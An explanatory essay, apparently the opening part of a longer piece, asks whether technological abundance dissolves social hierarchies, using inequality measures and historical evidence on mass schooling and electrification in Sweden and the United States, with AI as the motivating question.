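# Does technological abundance dissolve social hierarchies? The record from mass schooling to AI

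## What would it mean for abundance to dissolve a hierarchy?

Technological abundance is a large, lasting rise in what a society can produce per person. A social hierarchy is a stable ranking of people or groups by income, wealth, esteem or power. Over the past two centuries, mass literacy, electric power, the high-yielding wheat and rice of the Green Revolution and the internet have each added to abundance in societies that ranked people by class, sex and caste. Scholars still disagree about what happened to those rankings. Artificial intelligence has revived the debate because some people who build it or write about it expect it to create far more wealth than any earlier technology did.

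They think ownership matters because things are scarce. When there is too little food, housing or medicine, ownership determines who goes without, and power determines who owns what. If machines produced so much that the poorest person could live as a rich person lives now, nobody would go without. They expect that even a thousandfold difference in fortune above that level would then hardly matter, and neither would how a society divided its wealth or who governed it.

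That argument allows for two different outcomes. Abundance might bring levelling, a narrowing of the distance between ranks, which is different from everyone becoming better off. Or the ranks might stay as far apart as ever, but a person's rank would no longer decide much about their life. Researchers can test for levelling fairly directly with statistics on income and land. Testing whether rank has stopped mattering is harder, because it requires finding out what people at the bottom still cannot get or refuse, however comfortable they have become.

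### Four rankings

Income is what a person receives over a year from work, property and the state. Wealth is what a person owns, minus debts. Esteem, or status, is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and is relative by nature. Political power is the ability to make or block decisions that bind other people.

The idea that these do not always go together goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who traced the distribution of power in a community to class, status and party. The lecture notes *Sociology 250* explain that, for Weber, people can stand high on one of these and low on another. A newly qualified doctor with large student loans has a high income and negative wealth. A trader from a low caste may be richer than neighbours who will not eat with him. In 1900 a widow could own a mill but, in most countries, could not vote.

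Even manual workers differed widely in their ability to press a claim. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) note in *More Power to the People*, a study of early electrification in Sweden, that half of the country's metal workers belonged to a union around 1900, while farm labourers formed no lasting national union until 1918. A technology that moved men from farms to metalworking shops could therefore change their political influence as well as their pay. It could also raise their pay without changing who owned the shops, so a finding about one ranking is weak evidence about the other three.

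### Ratios, gaps and the Gini coefficient

When two people's incomes grow by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute gap widens. Finn Tarp and fellow economists illustrated this for VoxEU in 2016 with two people in Vietnam, one on $1 a day in 1986 and the other on $10. Over the next thirty years, growth on the scale Vietnam experienced would raise their incomes to $8 and $80. The richer person would still have ten times as much, but the gap would have grown from $9 to $72.

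These figures give some support to both sides of the argument over abundance. If necessities cost 10, the poorer person in the first example began with nothing to spare and ends with 20, which changes how that person lives. The richer person had 90 to spare and now has 290 to spend on houses, newspapers or election campaigns. For the gap to stay at 90 while the poorer income tripled, the richer income could have risen only to 120, a gain of 20 percent against 200 percent for the poorer person. Growth almost never favours the poor that strongly, so the absolute gap nearly always widens when a society gets richer, even in periods that most people would call equalising.

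The world as a whole has been through such a period. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* compares a person richer than 90 percent of humanity with a person richer than only 10 percent. The first person's income was 72 times the second's in 1950 and 32 times in 2022. The absolute gap between their incomes still widened if the poorer income rose more than about 2.3-fold in those 72 years. Tarp and colleagues found that relative global inequality fell between 1975 and 2010, mainly because China and India were catching up, while absolute inequality rose steeply. They did not conclude that growth was a mistake. Over a billion people left poverty in about the same period, and the absolute gaps between countries had become so large that even perfect equality within every country would not have returned absolute inequality to its level of forty years before.

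A ratio describes only two people, so to describe a whole population economists mostly use the Gini coefficient, which compares every person with every other. CORE Econ's *Measuring economic inequality* works it out for three people with incomes of 2, 4 and 12. The differences between the pairs are 2, 8 and 10, which average 6.67. Dividing that average by the mean income of 6 and halving the result gives a Gini of 0.56. Three equal incomes give 0, and one person holding all 18 gives 1. Tripling every income triples both the average difference and the mean, so the Gini, a relative measure, stays at 0.56 even though the gaps between incomes have widened.

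The Gini can also be the same for very different distributions. Incomes of 0, 8 and 10 have the same mean and the same three differences as 2, 4 and 12, so they also give 0.56, although the first society has two comfortable people and a destitute one and the second has one rich person and two poor ones. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) adds that the Gini responds more to changes around the middle of a distribution than to changes at its ends. In the United States, the share of income going to the richest 1 percent has risen proportionally much more than the Gini has. Top income shares are therefore also useful for judging whether a handful of owners are pulling away from everyone else.

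The Gini coefficient also depends on which income is measured. In the Netherlands in 2020 it was 0.40 for market income, which people receive from work and property, and 0.31 for disposable income, after taxes and benefits. According to CORE Econ, differences in redistribution are the main reason why disposable incomes are so much more unequal in some countries than in others. The same unit compares how pirates and the British navy shared their loot. Under the articles of the pirate ship *Royal Rover*, the division of the loot had a Gini of 0.06. When two British naval ships captured a Spanish treasure ship, the ordinary sailors shared about a quarter of the prize and the officers took the rest. Pirates and naval crews both captured ships with much the same equipment, and the difference in inequality came from their rules for sharing.

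### Pay, ownership and parents

People receive income mainly as pay for work or as profit, rent or interest from capital, meaning assets such as machines, buildings and software that help to produce things. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. Output then triples, and the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Workers now receive 90, which is 50 percent more than before, and owners receive 210, more than five times what they had. Both groups have gained, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 120.

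How much a falling labour share changes the ranking of people depends on who owns the capital. If every household owned an equal share of it, each would get more of its income from capital and less from work, and little else would change. Economists watch the labour share because ownership is usually much more concentrated than the ability to work. Technology alone does not determine the labour share. *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025) examines Swedish firms that appointed their first engineer with American experience to the board. These appointments were associated with more hiring before 1945, but with a smaller workforce and a smaller share of revenue going to labour afterwards. Jayes attributes the contrast to a change in how owners and managers ran companies.

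Absolute mobility measures whether children live better than their parents did, and relative mobility measures how far their rank differs from their parents' rank, whatever has happened to average living standards. If the families with incomes of 10 and 100 have children with incomes of 30 and 300, absolute mobility is complete and relative mobility is zero. If instead the poor family's child has 300 and the rich family's child has 30, relative mobility is as high as it can be, but the ratio between top and bottom is still ten. A society can therefore have high relative mobility without becoming more equal, or become more equal while every family keeps its rank.

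Occupational records can make this distinction hard to see. Leknes and Modalsli (2020) found in *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* that sons of unskilled workers were relatively likely to leave their fathers' kind of work in Norwegian municipalities that built hydropower plants. These sons may have overtaken other men's sons, or the number of better jobs may have grown, so that many could move up without anyone moving down.

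### Complements and substitutes

Whether a new technology raises or lowers workers' pay depends largely on whether it complements them or substitutes for them. It complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, as an electric drill does by letting a carpenter hang more doors in a day. It substitutes for workers if it does the work instead, as a dishwasher does for someone who used to wash dishes by hand.

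The same machine can replace workers in one setting and create jobs in another. In early twentieth-century Sweden, a three-horsepower electric motor cost about 420 kronor, less than an unskilled worker earned in a year. On a large farm, as Molinder and colleagues describe, it could thresh, clean and crush grain, making the hired hands who had done this by hand redundant. On a family farm, it mostly reduced the family's own work. In an engineering works, it let each machine run without the central drive shaft. Production expanded, and the firm needed more people to run machines, move material and pack goods, though craftsmen made up a smaller share of its workforce.

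Technology's effect on a given class of worker can also change over time. Economists call a technology skill-biased if it raises demand for skilled workers more than for unskilled ones, and many now see this as the normal effect of progress. But in nineteenth-century Britain, capital appears to have been a substitute for skilled workers, according to research by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Leknes and Modalsli cite. Acemoglu argues that unskilled labour was plentiful, so it was profitable to invent machines that used it. By the early twentieth century, American industries with more capital were employing better-educated workers and paying a larger wage premium for education.

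### Why early adopters mislead

Comparing places that have a technology with places that don't fails to show what the technology did to inequality, because richer places adopt first. *Community Effects of Electrification* (Schmidt and Moradi, 2022) shows that the government of Burkina Faso connected its more developed localities to the national grid. Of the 30 towns with more than 10,000 people in 1990, 28 had power by 2000, when nearly all villages had none. Someone who compared these towns with the villages would credit electricity with schools, roads and incomes that the towns had before they were connected. The internet has followed a similar path. The World Bank reported in 2026 that its use was almost universal in many high-income countries and below a quarter of the population in low-income ones.

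The size of this error is hard to guess, and even its direction can be surprising. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular guide to that year's economics prize, reports that American men born in the 1930s earned about 7 percent more for each extra year of schooling. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger estimated that the schooling itself raised earnings by 9 percent, though one would expect a figure below 7, since able and ambitious people stay in school longer. They compared men born at different times of year, because those born early in the year reached the legal leaving age after less time in class. The comparison is fair because the month of birth is a matter of chance.

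Their method is a natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstance rather than choice decided who received something first. Hydropower is a good example. A plant needs a large drop and plenty of water, which have little to do with how rich or unequal the surrounding parishes are. Early transmission was poor, so people in Norway had to use the power close to where the water fell. Investors built more than 140 plants there in the thirty years after 1890, mostly in rural areas, and no line from another region reached the capital until 1922. A parish's distance from a suitable waterfall was therefore roughly a matter of chance, and it affected how early the parish got electricity.

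The Swedish study by Molinder and colleagues shows the steps. The state built two big power plants, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned a line to join them. Parishes that happened to lie between the two got cheap access to electricity early. The economists compared 192 of these, out of 2,470 parishes in the country, with parishes elsewhere as they were in 1900, before the grid. The 192 had an average labour force of 651, against 638 elsewhere, with somewhat fewer farmers and somewhat more low-skilled workers. The number of strikes did not differ significantly.

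They then compared changes rather than levels. If some quantity rises by 30 in the connected parishes and by 10 in the others over the same years, the estimated effect of electricity is 20, because the connected parishes would probably have gained 10 anyway. The economists also checked for an unusual trend in the connected parishes before the line arrived and found none. The results were similar when they dropped the parishes nearest the plants, where building a dam might itself have brought money and trouble.

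Where nature provides no such random variation, researchers look for smaller sources of chance. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) combined nearness to early American hydroelectric plants with each industry's energy use before electrification, reasoning that industries that used more energy had more to gain. In Burkina Faso, the order in which localities got power depended mostly on engineering, but some never got it at all. Schmidt and Moradi therefore left those out and compared localities already connected with those still waiting.

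All these designs compare places that got a technology early with places that got it late, which is an important weakness for studying hierarchy. If a connected parish drew workers and trade away from its neighbours, part of the measured gain is the neighbours' loss. If electricity changed the whole country at once, by strengthening a national union or enriching a few shareholders in the capital, the change is the same in both groups of parishes, so the comparison doesn't capture it. Natural experiments work best for local wages and jobs. On national wealth and political power, historians have to rely more on the order of events and on comparisons between countries, so their conclusions deserve less confidence.

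### Why these four cases

Literacy, electricity, high-yielding seeds and the internet are useful cases because each reached a large part of the population and each affected something different (skill, energy, land and information, respectively). They arrived in societies with very different hierarchies, from Swedish parishes to Indian villages. All of them also spread unevenly enough that early adopters can be compared with latecomers.

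Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and none of the four cases was that large on its own. All four are also technologies that spread, which tilts the sample towards cases where many people gained something. The set omits oil and mineral booms, which produce great wealth with few workers and in that respect may resemble an automated economy more closely than mass schooling does. In all four cases, production still needed many people. Factories with electric motors hired machine hands, and landless labourers often sowed and harvested the new wheat.

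## Did schooling for everyone let the poor catch up?

Mass schooling started earlier than the other three expansions, and many of the governments that paid for it hoped it would preserve the social order. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues this in *Raised to Obey* (2024). She told Girardot, in *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking*, that she had noticed countries often had primary schools well before they had democracy. Her data on many more countries showed that in most of them the majority of children could attend primary school long before democracy arrived. Competition for poor people's votes cannot explain schools that oligarchs and absolute monarchs built.

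Frederick II of Prussia made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, after peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s. He worried that children who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks, and he wanted schools to keep them content in their villages. Reformers from France, the United States and Argentina visited Prussian schools and took the model home. Most children's education ended with primary school, because secondary schools and universities served the upper classes.

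### Schools after civil wars

Paglayan tested her argument on 40 countries in Europe and Latin America, using the share of children aged 5 to 14 who were in primary school each year between 1828 and 2015. For 23 of these countries, she had enrolment figures from before and after a civil war. She compared their enrolment, from ten years before each war to twenty years after it, with enrolment in countries that had not had a civil war. Enrolment in the two groups moved in parallel until the wars, then rose faster in the countries that had fought one. Twelve of the wars took place under undemocratic governments, in countries where enrolment had averaged 20 percent beforehand. She estimates that these wars raised it by 11.2 percentage points within twenty years. She found no such effect from banking crises.

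Paglayan acknowledges that civil wars often coincide with other upheavals that could also raise enrollment, so she looked more closely at Chile. In 1859 radical liberals in the northern mining province of Atacama led a popular revolt against the central government. They wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker president and less Church influence over the state. The government won within months. Congress had rejected bills for a national school system in 1843 and 1849, but in 1860 it passed one that abolished fees and put the curriculum, teacher training and inspection under central control.

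The government then expanded schooling most in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26 percent fewer primary schools if it had not rebelled. The aim was probably not to train miners, because neighbouring Coquimbo also depended on copper and silver but gained few schools after the army easily put down its revolt. The government does not seem to have been trying to appease the rebels either, since they had wanted the Church out of public affairs and their children were taught Christian doctrine.

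Reviewers have found gaps in this account. Zimmerman (2025), in *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, praises the book but complains that it never makes clear who counts as an "elite". He adds that many poor and Black Americans eagerly sought schooling because they expected it to improve their lives. He thinks the United States fits the theory badly because almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for public schools took off. Matus, in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, objects that the book shows teachers, parents and pupils doing very little, partly because it relies on official records. Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary, for example, helped revive a national culture that the empire had not set out to promote.

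Enrolment is also an imperfect measure of learning. England and Wales had some of the highest literacy in Europe in the later nineteenth century, although England was slow to build state schools. In Italy and Spain, national school laws achieved little where local authorities were unable or unwilling to carry them out.

The Chilean evidence establishes a motive in at least one country, and the pattern across countries makes the same motive likely in others. But a motive is weak evidence about results. Paglayan leaves open whether schools produced obedience, and allows that they may have helped some poor children to rise. To find out whether schools helped, sociologists have compared how far children from different classes got in school.

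### Why the gap moves up a level

The best-known study of this question covers Ireland, where secondary schooling grew slowly for decades and then surged in the late 1960s. In *Maximally Maintained Inequality*, Raftery and Hout (1993) studied people born between 1908 and 1956. They found that class differences in attainment declined overall. Class barriers remained, but they mattered less because the larger system was less selective.

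Their explanation starts from families who weigh the costs and benefits of keeping a child in school. If the number of places only keeps pace with population and the growth of the middle class, each class sends the same proportion of its children as before. If places grow faster than that, every class sends a larger proportion, but the advantage of the better-off persists. It shrinks only when nearly all better-off children already reach that level, so that most of the remaining places have to go to others. Lucas (2001), summarising the theory in *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, notes that class matters more again at a level of education if the public stops supporting it.

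Suppose a country has 100 children from better-off families and 100 from poorer ones. In the first generation, 60 of the better-off and 20 of the poorer finish secondary school. Half of the better-off finishers and a quarter of the poorer ones go on to university, which makes 30 and 5. A generation later, 98 of the better-off and 92 of the poorer finish secondary school, and the same proportions go on, which makes 49 and 23. The gap in finishing school has fallen from 40 percentage points to 6, while the gap in reaching university has risen slightly, from 25 points to 26.

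Sociologists usually measure such gaps with odds ratios. The odds of finishing school are the number who finish divided by the number who don't. In the first generation they are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the better-off and 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the poorer, so the odds ratio is 6. In the second generation it is 4.3. Among those who finish school, the odds of going on to university are 1 for the better-off and one third for the poorer in both generations, so that odds ratio stays at 3. Most poor children in the first generation missed university because they didn't finish school, while most in the second generation finished school but didn't go on to university.

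Percentage gaps can mislead because no group can go above 100 percent. Once the leading group nears that ceiling, the gap in points has to shrink, even if the leaders keep much of their advantage. The odds ratio does not have to fall with it.

Raftery and Hout could observe only the beginning of free secondary education in Ireland. People who had benefited from the reform began to appear as adults in surveys only after 1980, according to a later Irish study, *Class Inequalities in Educational Attainment among the Adult Population* (1999). Even so, the study found little evidence from other countries that expansion alone narrows class gaps, except where demand from the higher classes is saturated.

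British figures show the gap moving. *Educational Inequality, Educational Expansion and Intergenerational Mobility* (Blanden and Macmillan, 2016) combines surveys and school records for people born between 1958 and 2000. The table gives the percentage of a poorer and a richer group who reached three levels: five good passes in the GCSE exams taken at 16, at least one A-level (the exams taken at 18), and a university degree by 23. The odds ratios are calculated from these percentages.

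| Level reached | Year of birth | Poorer group | Richer group | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five good GCSEs | 1986 | 23.0 | 53.7 | 30.7 | 3.9 |
| Five good GCSEs | 1995 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| At least one A-level | 1958 | 7.1 | 25.9 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| At least one A-level | 1975–80 | 26.3 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 9.4 |
| At least one A-level | 1989–90 | 38.0 | 71.9 | 33.9 | 4.2 |
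| Degree by 23 | 1958 | 5.9 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 4.1 |
| Degree by 23 | 1979–85 | 10.2 | 44.3 | 34.1 | 7.0 |

The GCSE gap is between pupils who received free school meals and pupils who did not. The gaps at the other two levels are between the poorest and richest fifths of families. The gaps are therefore not strictly comparable across levels, but the trend within each level is informative. The A-level gap widened and then narrowed, and Blanden and Macmillan found the same pattern when they combined all their data. Better-off children take up a new level of schooling first, which widens the gap, and others catch up later.

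The British data fit the Irish theory only loosely. The A-level gap narrowed when just 72 percent of the richest fifth had an A-level, well short of nearly all of them. Lucas (2009) raised a deeper objection in *Stratification Theory, Socioeconomic Background, and Educational Attainment*, a formal analysis which concluded that no evidence could show the theory to be false. Raftery and Hout had said that the advantage shrinks at a saturated level only if expansion "cannot be accommodated in any other way". If the advantage doesn't shrink, a defender can always say that expansion was accommodated in some other way.

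### Better schooling at the same level

Lucas's own theory, effectively maintained inequality, is that better-off families compete for the quality of schooling once everyone has the same quantity. American pupils in the same grade may take very different courses. Schools once placed pupils on a single track for years, but by the 1990s sorting mostly happened through separate choices in each subject and year. School counsellors played a smaller role than before, so parents' knowledge mattered more. Middle-class parents secured the best courses for their own children and also fought as a group to stop schools from abolishing tracks.

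Earlier researchers had treated education as a series of decisions to stay or leave. Lucas also considered which kind of course pupils moved into, counting dropping out as one possible outcome, and took account of their latest results. Family background still had a substantial effect at stages that nearly everyone completed. *Effectively Maintained Inequality* therefore argues that background affects who completes a level of education until that level becomes universal, and then affects what kind of education people get there.

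Admission to elite universities is a clear example. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found in 2023 that children from the richest 1 percent of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of a dozen highly selective private colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. Blanden and Macmillan report that class gaps in Britain have not narrowed at the top levels of attainment. One weakness of the theory is that courses and colleges always differ in some way, so a researcher who looks for a qualitative difference between classes will probably find one. Lucas still regards it as falsifiable, and it would be wrong if rich and poor children took the same courses at the same universities.

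### Thirteen countries, then eight

In 1993 the sociologists Yossi Shavit and Hans-Peter Blossfeld published *Persistent Inequality*, in which national experts analysed thirteen countries, including the United States, Hungary and Taiwan. Schooling had expanded greatly in all of them, but in every country except Sweden and the Netherlands, the link between family background and educational attainment had stayed roughly the same for most of the century. For years most sociologists took this as the standard finding.

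Richard Breen and colleagues challenged the view that class inequality in education had persisted in their 2009 paper *Nonpersistent Inequality in Educational Attainment*. They studied men born in the first two thirds of the twentieth century in eight European countries and found a widespread decline in that inequality. They had expected this because schooling had become cheaper and working-class families had become better off. On this view, abundance did help to level education, by making it easier for poor families to do without a teenager's wages.

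The two studies differ partly because they asked different questions about the same kind of data. Shavit and Blossfeld's contributors mostly asked whether, among pupils who had finished one stage of schooling, the better-off were more likely to start the next. Breen and colleagues compared how far all children got. In the invented country above, the odds ratio for going on to university among those who finish school is 3 in both generations, which looks like persistent inequality. Among all 200 children it falls from 8.1 to 3.2, which looks like a large decline in inequality. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more relevant to a poor child's chances of getting a degree.

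Many of the surveys behind the 1993 book were small, whereas Breen and colleagues pooled many surveys for each country. If a survey covers 200 better-off and 200 poorer people of the same generation, and 40 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second reach some level of schooling, the odds ratio is 3.8, but the margin of error runs from about 2.3 to 6.1. If the true ratio fell to 3 in the next generation, a survey of that size would probably miss the change. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin runs from about 3.2 to 4.4. "No significant change" in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and the later study is the better guide to how far European children got in school. It does not settle whether poorer children's qualifications were worth as much as those of richer children, or whether families changed places. Gregory Clark, an economic historian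 who traced English lineages over four centuries, thinks families hardly changed places.

### Women overtook men

The gap between the sexes closed much more completely than the gap between classes. Early school systems often taught girls a different curriculum from boys, and universities admitted few women or none. In the United States, women were 39 percent of undergraduates in 1960, according to *The Homecoming of American College Women* (2006) by the economists Claudia Goldin, Lawrence Katz and Ilyana Kuziemko. They became the majority around 1980 and still are. In Ireland, young women's participation rose markedly during the 1980s and early 1990s, especially in higher education, while class inequalities in attainment barely changed.

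A likely reason for the contrast is that girls grow up in the same families as boys. A lawyer's daughter has the same books, income and advice at home as her brother, so she could catch up once colleges admitted her and she could expect a career. A labourer's son who gains the right to apply still lacks those advantages. Goldin and colleagues stress women's expectations of longer careers and later marriage, and girls' better preparation in school.

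Women's pay has only partly caught up with men's. American women working full time earned about 60 percent as much as men in 1960 and earn a little over 80 percent now, even though they have more schooling on average. Much of the remaining gap opens after the birth of a first child. Women's gains in schooling depended on law, contraception and social attitudes as well as on the number of places available.

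### The race between education and technology

Schooling can also reduce inequality without any child overtaking another, by changing what skills are worth. Goldin and Katz set out the mechanism in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), a history of American pay. Skill-biased technology pushes up the wage premium, the extra pay that education brings. Schools and colleges push it down by supplying more educated workers. In its simplest form,

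change in the premium = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) ÷ σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. Goldin and Katz put it at about 1.6 for college graduates and people who stopped at high school.

If the relative demand for graduates grows by 3 percent a year and the relative supply by 4 percent, the premium falls by about 0.6 percent a year. A graduate who earned twice as much as other workers would earn about 1.7 times as much after thirty years. If supply growth then drops to 2 percent while demand growth stays the same, the premium rises by about 0.6 percent a year. People who never went to college also gain in the first period, because they become scarcer relative to graduates.

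About 9 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. The pay advantage of educated workers fell in several stages between 1915 and 1980. The supply of college graduates then grew more slowly, and by 2005 their pay advantage was back at its 1915 level. Goldin and Katz argue that technology raised demand for skill throughout, and that whether pay gaps narrowed or widened depended mostly on how many people schools and colleges educated.

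They argue that wage-setting institutions mattered as well as supply and demand, especially in the 1940s and the late 1970s. Other economists give more weight to the fall in the real value of the minimum wage in the 1980s. The model compares pay between groups of workers and leaves out the owners of capital, so a country's supply of educated workers could outpace demand while the labour share still fell.

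In Britain, supply and demand for qualified workers have been closer to balance. Blanden and Macmillan estimate that the earnings advantage of each qualification held steady over about twenty years, although many more people had one, so demand must have grown about as fast as supply. That is encouraging for poorer children who gain GCSEs or A-levels that their parents lacked. However, the estimates cover only men in full-time work and cannot distinguish elite universities' degrees from others. If credentials are partly positional goods, worth more when fewer people have them, richer children may keep their lead by earning rarer ones.

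### Who goes to university now

Rich countries' class gaps are now widest in higher education, which is still expanding. *Effectively Reduced Inequalities?* (2022), an account of research with Jennifer Lee and Genesis Arteta, explains that an apparent surge in college entry among low-income Americans was largely a data error. A federal data series showed their entry rate rising sharply from 2014 until it matched that of middle-income school leavers. But about 15 percent of recent high school graduates in the survey were never observed living with their parents, so their family income was unknown. The researchers estimated the missing incomes and checked the results against a survey that follows people throughout their lives. They found that the gap between low- and middle-income school leavers remained large from 2014 to 2018, though it may have narrowed somewhat. Income gaps in obtaining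 a degree also remained.

International data look similar. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *Education at a Glance 2025* that 70 percent of young adults with at least one parent educated beyond school had a qualification at that level themselves, compared with 26 percent of those whose parents had not finished upper secondary school. That is an odds ratio of 6.6.

In England, higher education entry among the poorest fifth of young people rose from 12 to 17.8 percent between those born in 1986 and those born in 1991, while entry among the richest fifth rose from 52 to 55 percent. The odds of entry for the richest fifth fell from 7.9 to 5.6 times those for the poorest. The catching up has since stalled, according to government figures published in October 2024, which divide pupils by whether they had been eligible for free school meals. Among eligible pupils,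 29 percent entered higher education by age 19, against just under 50 percent of the rest. The gap of almost 21 points was the widest the government had recorded.

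## Did electric power favour workers or factory owners?

Goldin and Katz count electricity among the technologies that raised demand for schooling. They reported in 1998 that American industries which used more electricity also employed better-educated workers. But in early twentieth-century Sweden, electric power seems to have done most for people with little schooling, who should have gained least if it worked the same way everywhere. In the United States, factory records show that the gains favoured the best-paid workers and the owners.

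### A motor for every machine

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned a long metal shaft, and leather belts carried the shaft's motion to each machine. Belts and shafts wasted energy, so owners packed the machines close to the engine, and labourers carried half-finished goods between them. Even if only three machines had work to do, the engine had to turn the whole system.

Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners no longer needed this layout. They could line the machines up in the order of the work, so that material moved in one direction from start to finish, and they could shut down part of the building for repairs while the rest kept running. Electricity supplied less than 10 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and almost 80 percent in 1930.

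Cheaper energy was the smaller part of electric power's appeal to factory owners, who could save far more by rearranging the floor to reduce the work of moving materials. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites one estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, and another that moving materials took more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

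The people who did the carrying were therefore at risk, as were craftsmen who knew how to make a product from start to finish. Factories replaced many of these craftsmen with operatives, semi-skilled workers who each tended a machine. The new plants were also larger, so they needed more clerks and managers.

Many of the new operatives came from farms. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, studied American counties between 1910 and 1940. Like the Scandinavian studies, theirs used nearness to good hydropower sites to isolate the effect of new power lines. The share of working men employed as operatives rose by 6.5 percentage points, and electrification accounts for 3.5 of these. The share who were farmers fell by 11.3 points, and electrification accounts for 2.9. Electrification affected farmers' sons who became machine hands very differently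 from craftsmen who lost their places to machine hands.

### A Swedish parish and a North Carolina factory

The Swedish evidence on incomes comes from the parishes along the Western Line, which joined two of the state's big power plants in 1921. *Power for progress* (Jayes, Molinder and Enflo, 2025) uses the 1930 census, which recorded income and schooling, to compare people born along the line with people born in nearby parishes off it. Birthplace matters because ambitious people move to places that are doing well. Grouping people by where they lived might have made newcomers' higher pay look like an effect of electricity.

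Jayes reports in his thesis that people born along the line earned roughly 30 to 45 percent more in 1930, after accounting for other differences between individuals and parishes. The economists estimated the effect separately at different income levels, so that a large gain for a few rich people would not be mistaken for a general one. Low earners and people with only primary schooling gained the most, local inequality fell, and unemployment did not rise. Fewer people worked as farm labourers, and more had factory jobs, jobs connected with electricity or farms of their own. People who had stayed in their home parish gained more than people who had moved in.

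The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Earlier Swedish censuses recorded no incomes, so the economists could not check whether people along the line had earned more before it arrived, only that the parishes had had a similar mix of occupations. Archivists had digitised only about 30 percent of parishes, and some of the poorest earners are missing because the income figures depended on tax thresholds.

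Damron studied factories instead of people, using the 1905 to 1926 editions of the North Carolina Department of Labor and Printing's yearly reports on individual manufacturers. He could follow 714 cotton mills over time, and the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. He compared each mill before and after it electrified, which keeps the advantage of mills that always had good managers from being mistaken for an effect of electricity. Other industries were harder to follow because small firms reported under changing names, such as a manufacturer listed as "Jug Town" in 1915 and "W. M. Penland" in 1918. In those industries, he mostly compared electrified plants with similar plants that had not electrified.

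Damron found that electrified factories produced more in total and more per worker, and paid higher average wages. The best-paid workers in a factory gained more than the lowest-paid. The best-paid women gained too, so the higher wages cannot simply reflect a few skilled men hired to maintain the motors. The labour share fell because output grew faster than the wage bill. Damron concludes that owners replaced unskilled labour with machines and energy.

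### Why the two findings differ

Part of the difference comes from which workers each study's data covered. Suppose a parish has three workers: a farm labourer who earns 500 kronor a year, a machine hand who earns 900 and a foreman who earns 1,500. The factory electrifies, raises the machine hand's pay by 10 percent and the foreman's by 20 percent, and hires the farm labourer as a second machine hand. The foreman now earns 1,800 and the other two earn 990 each. Inside the factory, the foreman's pay has risen from 1.7 to 1.8 times a machine hand's, but across the parish the Gini coefficient has fallen from 0.34 to 0.21. Someone using only the factory's books would conclude that electricity favoured the better-paid, while someone using only the census would conclude that it favoured the poor.

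Prado and Theodoridis's *Electricity and the Technology–Skill Complementarity* repeated Goldin and Katz's test with Sweden's 1931 industrial census. According to Molinder and colleagues, it also found that electricity was associated with demand for skill, though more weakly than in the United States. So even in Sweden, electricity's levelling effect shrinks or disappears when researchers look only at manufacturing.

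But moves from farm to factory cannot explain everything, because Jayes and his co-authors found that most of the income gain in the connected parishes came within broad occupational groups. Some of that gain may have come from people moving to better jobs within the same group, but people who kept their old kind of work also seem to have earned more. Competition for labour would explain this, since a farmer has to pay more to keep farmhands once a nearby factory is hiring. Employers in North Carolina probably faced less of this pressure, because the region had many poor farm families for whom any mill job was an improvement.

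In 1919 cotton textiles employed 43 percent of North Carolina's industrial workers, whereas Sweden's early electrified firms included many engineering works. This difference would help explain the contrast between the two places if cotton mills were unusually hard on labour. But the fall in North Carolina's labour share was measured only in other industries, because the state's reports on cotton mills left out the total wage bill needed to calculate it.

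Who owned the motors may matter more. Swedish family farms could afford a small electric motor, and Vattenfall, the state's power company, encouraged farmers to form cooperatives that built and ran the local lines. Many of the people who gained from electricity in rural Sweden were thus both owners and workers. In North Carolina, factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by partnerships or individuals. Damron suspects that smaller owners could not raise the money.

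The Swedish study also cannot show what happened to the labour share, because a factory's shareholders may have lived outside the parish. Workers there could have earned 30 percent more while the owners' profits doubled. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other on how income was divided between workers and owners, since only one of them measured it.

Electricity alone did not narrow Sweden's pay gaps. *Skill Premium in Sweden, 1900–1950* (Heikkuri, 2024) uses tax records to show that the pay advantage of skilled workers fell throughout the half-century, and fastest after 1930, although electric motors were already widespread in industry by 1920. Heikkuri suggests other causes, including informal schooling, emigration and trade unions. Skilled workers' advantage shrank in much the same way in the United States, even though electrified factories in North Carolina had been widening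 it, so other forces must have outweighed any effect the motors had.

### Strikes for higher pay

If Swedish employers were competing for labour, workers should have been able to ask for more, and the strike study by Molinder and colleagues shows that they did ask for more. After a parish joined the Western Line, the number of strikes rose by about 11 percent relative to other parishes and the number of strikers by about 42 percent. The chance of any strike in a four-year period rose by about 8 percentage points.

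If strikes increase after new machines arrive, the reason could easily be that people fear for their jobs. In England in the 1830s, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth have shown that the new machines caused unrest, and that the protests were worse where workers were poor and had few other job options. Eighty years later, Swedish farms used electric motors for threshing.

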